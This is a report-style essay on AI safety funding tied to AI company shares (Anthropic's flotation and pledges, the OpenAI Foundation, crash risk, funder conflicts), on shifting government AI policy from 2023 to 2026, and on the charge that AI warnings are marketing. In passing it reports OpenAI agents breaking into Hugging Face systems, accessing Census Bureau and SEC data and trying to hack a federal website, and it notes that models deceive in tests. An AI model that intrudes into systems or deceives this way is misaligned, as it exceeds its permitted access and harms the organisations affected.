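FTX failed for reasons unrelated to AI. On 30 November, less than three weeks after the bankruptcy, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and companies began to invest far more heavily in AI. The collapse took away safety money just as the technology started to spread, but it did less damage than it might have because the remaining large donors did not hold FTX's assets.

Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. But having several funders gives a group little protection if all the funders hold shares in the same few AI companies.

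### Anthropic's flotation and its pledge

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026. According to "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (Associated Press, November 2026), it offered 980 million shares at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, which rose to roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day.

A month earlier, the company had promised 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $75 billion. A rise to $2.25 trillion would allow the board to increase the stake to 7%, worth $157.5 billion, which is more than double the initial amount.

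Estimates of what the same 5% is worth have varied widely. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued it at $100 billion, assuming that Anthropic would be worth $2 trillion. Three days before trading began, AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) put it at around $70 billion. At the first day's closing price, the stake was worth $87.5 billion. Within a week the shares had fallen below the offer price (Thomas Terrats, "Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?", Fortune, December 2026), making the stake worth less than $75 billion. By 4 December, according to Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating..." (December 2026), the shares were about 45% above the offer price and the stake was worth about $109 billion. In two weeks the fund's value had changed by much more than donors have ever spent on AI safety.

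None of this money is specifically for safety research. Anthropic said it will keep its research on safety and interpretability (how models work internally) in-house because that work has commercial as well as public value. It suggested that the fund could make large donations to traditional nonprofits, make payments to particular groups of people, and help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund could still support outside safety research, but the announcement doesn't require it to.

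### The founders and the OpenAI Foundation

Anthropic's seven co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Pollard values this pledge at $112 billion at the offer price, which implies that their shares are worth about $140 billion in total. They have not said publicly how much will go to AI safety. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, became friends while discussing which charities do the most good, so their interest in effective giving predates their wealth, but it covered charitable causes in general.

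The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI. Olson valued the stake at about $130 billion, which matches OpenAI's late-2025 valuation of $500 billion. *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported that OpenAI had since lowered its proposed valuation by $150 billion, to $1.25 trillion. At that price, a 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, $39 billion less than before the cut.

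In October 2025 the foundation announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against harm from AI. The announcement did not divide the money between them or set a date for spending it. The foundation would keep its promise whether it spent 1% of the money ($250 million) or half of it ($12.5 billion) on resilience.

| Source of money | Status | Amount | Amount reserved for AI safety |
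|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, since 2014 | Grants, all causes | More than $8 billion | Part of the total |
| FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Awards, some never paid | $132 million | About $32 million |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | Pledge, needs stockholder approval | $87.5 billion at a company value of $1.75 trillion | None stated |
| Anthropic's founders | Pledge | $112 billion at the offer price | None stated |
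| OpenAI Foundation | Commitment | $25 billion | Part, share not stated |
| AI donors in general | Projection | $37 billion to $40 billion a year | None stated |

### The projection of $40 billion a year

Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, made the higher of the two projections in the table. He told Semafor in September 2026 that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, equal to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that the figure came from a model and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, had published a similar estimate of at least $37 billion in May. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) made a narrower forecast, limited to the effective altruism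 movement, which it described as still recovering from FTX.

Berger's figure covers every charitable cause. If 2% of it went to AI safety, the field would get another $800 million a year, which might double current spending. At 10%, it would get $4 billion, far more than it could use well with today's grantmakers.

Early donations suggest that causes other than AI safety will get a good deal of the money. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes a gift to improve the lives of chickens, pigs and other farm animals, made after a popular technology podcast drew attention to them. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion and said it expected considerably more funding for such work.

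Charities are already spending in anticipation of these gifts. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has secured investment to supply many more of the mobile phones that recipients need. Its chief executive, Nick Allardice, told Pollard that he had "cautious optimism" but could not foresee the future. These preparations are an example of the coordinating effect of expectations that Van Lente describes. Safety groups will also have to choose whether to hire before the money arrives. A group that waits may grow too slowly to use the money, while one that hires early could end up in the position of the Future Fund's grantees.

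### Why pledged money may arrive late

Many Anthropic employees could not sell or donate most of their shares when trading began and must wait until spring 2027. Those who give early can multiply their donations. Olson reports that the company matched early employees' gifts three to one, turning a $1 million donation into $4 million, and that about half of staff take part in matching. Anthropic matches gifts of shares with its own stock, so charities that wait to sell it face the same risk as the donors.

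Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, accounts that let people give away shares and claim a tax deduction immediately but choose the charities later. Goldberg and Allardice (2026) complain in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists* that more than $300 billion is sitting in such accounts in the United States. About a quarter of the assets leave each year, and a substantial part of that moves to other donor-advised funds. The law does not require these funds to pay out anything, whereas private foundations must distribute at least 5% of their assets a year.

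The writers have an interest in faster giving, since one runs a charity and the other an organisation that advises donors. The comparison with foundations is also weaker than it looks, because an average payout of a quarter is well above 5%, even if some of it goes to other funds. But that average includes accounts that have paid out nothing for years. A donor who worries that dangerous AI will arrive within five years should care a great deal about such delays.

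Anthropic's fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns. The company says it chose this form over a charity because an LLC allows more kinds of giving. An LLC also avoids the 5% rule, which would require the fund to pay out about $4.4 billion a year on a stake worth $87.5 billion. Anthropic has announced what the fund will hold but not a schedule for spending it.

### What a crash would do

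In October 2026 Austin Chen, who runs a platform for funding charitable projects, prepared a list of questions for a meeting on AI safety strategy. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely the main AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Anthropic's model Claude had put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. Both estimates are guesses, but even a 10% chance is a serious risk for an organisation that needs to pay salaries.

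An 80% fall would have the following effect on the largest holdings:

| Holding | Value before the fall | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 5% pledge, company at $1.75 trillion | $87.5 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Founders' 80% pledge, at the offer price | $112 billion | $22.4 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation's 26%, company at $1.25 trillion | $325 billion | $65 billion |

Even the reduced holdings could pay for all current outside safety research for years, but donors whose fortunes have just fallen by four-fifths may stop giving, or keep the money for causes that seem more urgent. Employees with fewer shares could lose their jobs as well as their savings. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, who helped to replace FTX's money, are also heavily exposed to AI. Both were early investors in Anthropic. In an AI crash, the donors whom safety groups would normally ask for emergency help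 would be losing money too.

Another of Chen's commenters suggested that the loss might not matter much, because "funding is worth much less in that world". If AI companies lost most of their value because progress had stalled, dangerous systems would be further away and researchers would have more time. The same argument gives donors a reason to keep their AI shares, a strategy investors call mission hedging. The shares should be worth most if AI advances very quickly, which is when safety research would be most urgent.

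The argument works only if share prices and danger rise and fall together, and they could easily diverge. A price war with cheap Chinese models could destroy American companies' profits while the technology kept improving. Chen's own example is a government that shuts down Anthropic in favour of a competitor's system. Investors might also sell their shares after a serious accident, when outside researchers would have the most to investigate. Telecommunications companies lost enormous value after 2000, but internet use grew every year, and online crime grew with it.

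Donors who take the risk of a crash seriously can sell some shares now and hold cash or government bonds, or pay several years of grants in advance. They would gain less if the price kept rising. But in a crash, $10 million in the bank is more useful to a research group than a promise of $20 million in shares, because the group can plan around the cash.

### Critics who depend on the labs' share price

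The source of safety funding matters even without a crash. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups. One was Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that Stan reports runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

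A group might want to publish evidence of a dangerous flaw in one of Anthropic's models. If the report lowered the share price by only 1%, a fund holding 5% of the company at a $1.75 trillion valuation would lose $875 million, which could be more than all donors now give to AI safety in a year. A donor who had promised to give the shares away would have no selfish reason to suppress the report, but might sincerely believe that the lost money would have saved more lives than the report could. This conflict is harder to detect than greed because the people involved can feel they are acting responsibly.

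Funders and labs also share staff and personal ties. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the funder, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, and went to work at Anthropic in 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a similar move after almost seven years at the funder, where he had led research on how soon transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. At Anthropic he would help design the character of the company's model. People who know a technology well often move between the few organisations that work on it, and some of Carlsmith's readers may prefer to have him inside a lab. But a grantmaker reviewing criticism of Anthropic may now be judging former colleagues.

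Moskovitz and Tuna have tried to reduce their conflict of interest. A spokesperson said that in 2025 they moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. They have not disclosed which nonprofit, so outsiders cannot tell how much Coefficient Giving's future grants depend on the shares.

So far there is little sign that AI wealth has silenced critics. The Center for AI Safety, which has received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy, published its statement against Anthropic the day before the company's shares began trading, a particularly bad time for shareholders. However, most of the new money has not been paid out yet, and the Center received its grants when Anthropic was worth a tiny fraction of its present value. A group that criticises its donors is also easier to notice than one that quietly drops a project because it might upset them.

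The managers who controlled the budget of the genome project's ethics programme were able to narrow its role in policy. Anthropic would have even more control over a safety programme financed by its own fund, because it could change the fund's priorities at any time. Researchers would be in a stronger position if donors sold their shares first and gave the cash to a separate body. Its grantmakers would hold no AI stock and could not lose the money for approving an unwelcome study.

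## Governments between growth promises and safety, 2023 to 2026

Governments can pay for safety research without owning AI shares, and only they can turn a company's safety pledge into a legal duty. But they also want the growth that AI companies promise. In 2023 the American and British governments treated advanced AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. By 2025 they and the European Union were treating it mainly as an economic opportunity, and in 2026 the US government began to move back toward its 2023 view.

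### Bletchley and the first institutes

Britain's first large investment in AI safety was also intended to promote economic growth. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a taskforce to help the country build and adopt foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Led by the technology investor Ian Hogarth, the taskforce came to focus on testing these models for dangerous abilities. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

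Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there with the European Union. They agreed that AI could "transform and enhance human wellbeing, peace and prosperity" and that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both statements depend on the same forecast of very powerful AI.

Two days before the summit, President Biden had signed an order that required companies to report their safety tests to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. His administration then set up an American AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2024, less than a tenth of the British sum, although the two amounts cover different periods. Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model, so both relied on companies to cooperate.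 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to do so with the American institute in August 2024.

### Paris and two new names

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report safety tests. Three days later he signed his own order. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes the new order's claim that the country must "act decisively to retain global leadership in artificial intelligence".

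France hosted the next big summit in Paris that February and called it the AI Action Summit. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, and he warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission had used almost the same image about nuclear power in 1955. About 60 countries signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain did not.

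Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the change would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The institute would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on freedom of speech. Kyle also said its work would not change, and its funding supports that claim. It kept a budget of about £66 million a year, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research with partners including Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic.

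The director of the American AI Safety Institute left in February 2025, and in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute's standards had always been voluntary. CAISI remained AI companies' main government contact for testing and was also given the task of assessing foreign models. That autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The change also combined safety testing with the promotion of American industry, a much milder form of the arrangement that led Congress to split the Atomic Energy Commission.

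The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, promised "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance" and told agencies to remove rules that held AI back. Federal funders were to consider whether a state's AI laws were too burdensome before giving the state AI funding. The plan also recommended research on how AI models work and how to control them, and asked CAISI to test the most capable models for national security risks. This gave CAISI more work, but any increase in its budget had to come from Congress.

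### New Delhi and the European delay

India called its February 2026 summit the AI Impact Summit and organised it around "People, Planet and Progress". Safe and trusted AI was one of seven working themes, whereas safety had been the whole agenda at Bletchley. Large investment announcements again accompanied the summit. Reliance, one of India's biggest companies, said it would spend $110 billion on AI and data centres over seven years. The summit created no binding duties, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said there that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI".

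The European Union had more safety rules to relax because it had already passed the AI Act in 2024. The act imposes safety requirements on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire or lend to, and most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission publicly refused, but that November it proposed a delay of up to 16 months for most high-risk uses and a year for AI built into regulated products.

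The Commission said the wider package of changes would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029 and give them "more time innovating and scaling-up". It also had a practical reason, since the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates of December 2027 and August 2028.

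The delay gave more time to companies such as banks that use algorithms to judge borrowers. It did not change the Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025. These developers are the labs most likely to build dangerous AI.

### How a belief about AI became a legal threshold

The Act treats these two groups differently because legislators wrote its rules at different times and with different ideas of AI in mind. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine traces the high-risk rules to a series of scandals after 2016. Amazon built a recruiting tool that marked down applications containing the word "women's", and the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to wrongly accuse thousands of families of benefit fraud. The Act's list of high-risk uses closely follows such cases.

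ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the law was already well advanced, and it did not fit any of the categories. Legislators had little evidence of what general-purpose models might do. According to Boine, they turned to AI safety researchers, many of whom believed in scaling laws. These are formulas, which OpenAI researchers published in 2020, for how a language model improves as its developers add data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and computing power. For computing power the relationship is roughly

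error ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the amount of computing used in training, and the error measures how badly the model predicts text. Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an improvement of 11%.

The researchers proposed computing power as a stand-in for risk, and the Act now presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The model's developer must then assess the risks, test the model against attacks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The formula predicts only how well a model will guess text, so legislators also had to assume that lower error makes models more capable and that more capable models are more dangerous.

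Companies tell investors that more computing power reliably produces more capable AI, and this claim helped to create legal duties for those companies. It also left a gap, which Boine illustrates with companion chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. By her account, one persuaded a 14-year-old to take his own life, yet such products can run on models well below the computing threshold and may not fall into any high-risk category.

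Boine's explanation is plausible because the researchers' measure, computing power, appears in the law. But she does not cite negotiating drafts or interviews that would show why legislators accepted it. Computing power is easy to measure before a model's release, so a legislator who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI could still have preferred it to vaguer tests.

Her other case study is the race with China. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, and two months later China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. American writers and officials took up the comparison. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former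 Google chief executive, warned that the United States depended on Taiwanese chips, and in 2022 Congress approved $52 billion in subsidies for chip makers.

Boine notes that the Chinese plan did not mention the United States, and that Canada had already published a strategy with similar ambitions. She argues that Americans created part of the rivalry by describing it as a cold war, because measures to contain China gave it good reason to become self-sufficient. The later steps in this account are better supported than the first, that Go influenced the Chinese plan. That claim comes mainly from Lee, and a national plan published two months after the second match was probably well under way before it.

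### What texts can and cannot show

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos by their picture of the future, their values, their view of science and how much choice they leave people. One came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone, and represented people worried about extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" represented those who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute represented scholars concerned with present harms such as discrimination.

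They found that all three treat the future as largely settled unless people adopt the author's remedy, whether that is a global halt, a free market or community control. They then looked for the same thinking in government policy. Biden's threshold rested on the assumption that more computing power means more danger, and Trump's order on the assumption that AI progress is a race. The British institute fitted the pattern less well because it studied both catastrophic risks and harms already visible.

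The comparison is useful for describing the policies, but one text cannot represent a whole movement. The paper also does not establish whether the ideas reached policymakers through lobbying, the press or some other route, and it suggests interviewing the people involved.

Bareis and Katzenbach (2022) examined AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive. They also argued that investments create a need for returns and that promises create a need to deliver. This is close to van Lente's account of promises becoming requirements. Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the draft AI Act and found that different groups held conflicting ideas of what AI is and how far law should guide it. Because the respondents were addressing lawmakers directly, their responses are closer to an actual decision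 than a manifesto is.

*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025), a Cardiff University study, is a close reading of 31 English-language texts, most of them published in the year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers chose texts to cover the main positions, with 13 by enthusiasts, 10 by people who feared catastrophe, 5 by critics of both groups and 3 with mixed views. They are mainly concerned about democracy, and argue that constant talk of speed and urgency leaves voters and legislators only reacting to AI when they could be deciding what companies should build. They also argue that the writers of these texts overstated how fast AI was developing, but progress since then has overtaken much of that technical argument.

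The 31 texts come from technology commentators, including company leaders and investors, so the study shows what policymakers may have heard but not what persuaded them. A close match between a manifesto and a law would not prove influence. Legislators may borrow a text's language after deciding on other grounds, and the manifesto and the law may both be responses to the same event, such as the release of ChatGPT. Records of officials' meetings with companies could help separate these explanations. Researchers would also have to include popular stories that never became policy, because studying only the successful ones will make stories look more powerful than they are.

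### Washington turns back towards oversight

In June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before other users get them. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) contrasted the order with the administration's earlier approach. But companies take part voluntarily, and the government gained no power to block a release, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026).

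The order covers models with advanced abilities in hacking and cyber defence. The National Security Agency sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Iris Liu objects that nobody outside government can catch the agency's mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI developers for money, do the assessment instead. The administration finished its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

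In September, Trump told the United Nations that he would say "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". On 29 September he ordered the federal government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The term had meant AI far beyond human ability, which is the industry's largest promise. In official documents it now also covers existing products such as spam filters.

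On the same day, technology executives signed an accord that *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Vance's position had changed little since Paris. He praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

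The administration's practice was changing faster. In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December the Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, and suggests that the administration was already, in effect, approving models before release. If so, a voluntary system had become nearly compulsory without a new law. A president can end such a system without legislation, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rule.

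### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. A company that broke the ban could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison.

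In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Most researchers would call a system that only matches people AGI. The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive people or to help design weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Existing models can deceive in tests, so a strict reading might cover products on sale today. A broad definition makes the ban harder to evade, but it also gives opponents an easy argument against it.

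Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory US pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such an agreement a goal of US policy, and Sanders compared negotiating one to Ronald Reagan's nuclear arms talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for confronting the risks but called for a "more measured approach".

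The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It will expire when that Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Casar has since made a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026).

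Three less sweeping proposals were on the table by December. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
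| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The Act would therefore let CAISI slow innovators down, although Lutnick renamed the office to free them from standards. Most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost at once.

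None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws, a change from earlier efforts in Congress. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators offered more in exchange for overriding state laws. Their draft would also give companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

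### Did company promises cause the swings?

Companies supplied many of the arguments for growth. In its submission to the 2025 Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws and warned about Chinese competition. European companies asked for a pause in the AI Act four months before the Commission proposed one. The timing is consistent with companies having influenced the Commission, but the late standards would have given it a reason to delay anyway.

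Company promises explain the American record less well, because Washington did not follow the labs when they asked for more regulation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were all calling for greater oversight, and Cappelletti reports that Trump resisted. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology chief executives were also urging the United Nations to act. In Paris, Vance had told governments to be suspicious when a large company asks for safety rules, because the rules may protect it from competitors. Governments can choose which parts of a promise to believe, and the administration accepted the companies' growth forecasts but discounted their warnings.

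### China and changes of government

Rivalry with China was present throughout, so it cannot by itself explain why policy changed direction. Schmidt's commission described a race in 2021, two years before American and Chinese officials signed the same declaration at Bletchley. The rivalry intensified in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. But Trump revoked Biden's order on the day of that release, before most politicians had heard of the company.

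Rivalry with China helps explain which safety work survived. Both renamed institutes could defend testing for cyberattacks and weapons as national security, a justification that research on bias lacked. The 2026 order gave the lead to an intelligence agency. Fear of China can also support a case for restraint. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", but AI safety was on the agenda when he met Xi Jinping the same week. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards".

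The change of government best explains the shift in American AI policy in January 2025. The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation, and Trump repealed it within hours of taking office. The decision therefore came before both the Paris summit and DeepSeek's success.

Changes of leadership do not explain safety policy elsewhere. In Britain, Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and soon shelved £1.3 billion of planned spending on computing and AI, but it kept the safety institute. Ursula von der Leyen led the European Commission both when it proposed the AI Act in 2021 and when it later proposed delaying the Act. In the United States, the president who ended the reporting rule in 2025 was still in office when his administration began reviewing models in 2026.

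That last change probably came more from what AI systems had started to do. The June order dealt with hacking, where officials could see the danger for themselves. In September Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website. These incidents came too late to explain the June order, but they may well have influenced the stronger measures that autumn. Accidents had likewise done more than forecasts to strengthen oversight of reactors and gene therapy.

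Elections may also have influenced policy before the winners took office. A safety researcher's public resignation from Anthropic drew wide attention in September, two months before the midterm elections. Possible presidential candidates hurried to publish AI plans, and Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. The Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. The sponsors of the December proposals were therefore writing for a Congress more likely to pass them, though any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

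## Are warnings about AI a form of marketing?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, he wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Many commentators replied that it was a marketing stunt, or at least worked like one.

One version of the charge is that warnings about AI's dangers advertise its power. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies raising enormous sums need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. A buyer may conclude that such a machine "can surely handle some work emails". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise claims that stories about rogue AI impress potential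 investors.

Another version of this criticism is that talk of distant danger distracts from present harm. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes this complaint in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. She says talk of extinction pushes aside current risks, such as military AI that already helps to kill people.

Critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage. If AI is extremely dangerous, governments might allow only a few large companies to build it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects all these charges but calls this one the most popular. JD Vance made the same accusation in his Paris speech.

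### What "criti-hype" means

Many of these critics use Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype", which he defines as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a definition Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel was writing about critics and journalists who take a promoter's claims about a technology at face value and turn them into nightmare scenarios. In the introduction to *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, an interview with Vinsel, Vice's technology journalists admitted that they were fond of doing this.

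The word's meaning has since shifted. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) applies it to AI companies' own staff and defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This is a more serious accusation, because an outside critic who exaggerates what a product can do may be mistaken, but an employee who owns shares can profit from the exaggeration.

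The more careful critics do not accuse anyone of lying. Seymour believes that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic scientist who publicly supported him, mean what they say. Serazio thinks a warning can be sincere and still help sell the product, "intentional or not". Showing that the speakers are sincere therefore rebuts only the claim that the warnings are a trick.

### Why gloomy forecasts spread

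Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, attributes the popularity of dark forecasts to the limited time people have to read and watch things. A forecast has to be striking to get noticed, and a field that gets noticed can raise money more easily. In Audétat's view, funders find a popular vision of the future hard to ignore whether the public is enthusiastic or worried about it.

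Audétat's main example is a 2013 study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford used an algorithm to assess 702 occupations and estimated that computers could replace workers in 47% of American jobs. News organisations worldwide repeated the figure. The following year, the Pew Research Center published predictions by experts that AI would create enough jobs to balance the losses, and hardly anyone reported it. Audétat thinks this was because it contained no startling number. He also suggests that by about 2010 promises of ending disease and ageing had become too optimistic to believe, so predictions of disruption sounded more credible.

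This explains well why journalists repeat some forecasts and ignore others, but it explains investment less well. Frey and Osborne were not selling AI, and Audétat does not measure whether gloomy coverage attracted more money than cheerful coverage would have. Neural networks also began to work much better in those years, which gave investors a more direct reason to invest.

Audétat adds that the dark forecasts became less frequent after March 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona and the Cambridge Analytica data scandal broke. If he is right, an imagined danger such as machines taking every job may make AI seem important, while actual harm such as a death on the road makes people doubt a particular product.

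### A review of 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) studied how academics argue for existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. In September 2024 they searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science and found 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, 78 records after reading the abstracts, and 29 after reading the papers. At least two of the three authors read each of the remaining 81.

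Bareis and colleagues found the papers' arguments weak in several ways. Many papers defined dangerous AI by qualities such as consciousness or sentience, without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Few clearly defined AGI. Many gave figures that nobody knows how to calculate. One argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another suggested that building AI from language models could cut the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make an author look like an expert and imply that somebody must act. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on.

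The review concludes that these scenarios are closer to "wishful worries", meaning problems it would be nice to have, than to futures policymakers should prioritize. It also endorses two versions of the marketing accusation, saying that powerful companies promote AGI to raise their own value and that attention given to an imagined future is unavailable for present problems.

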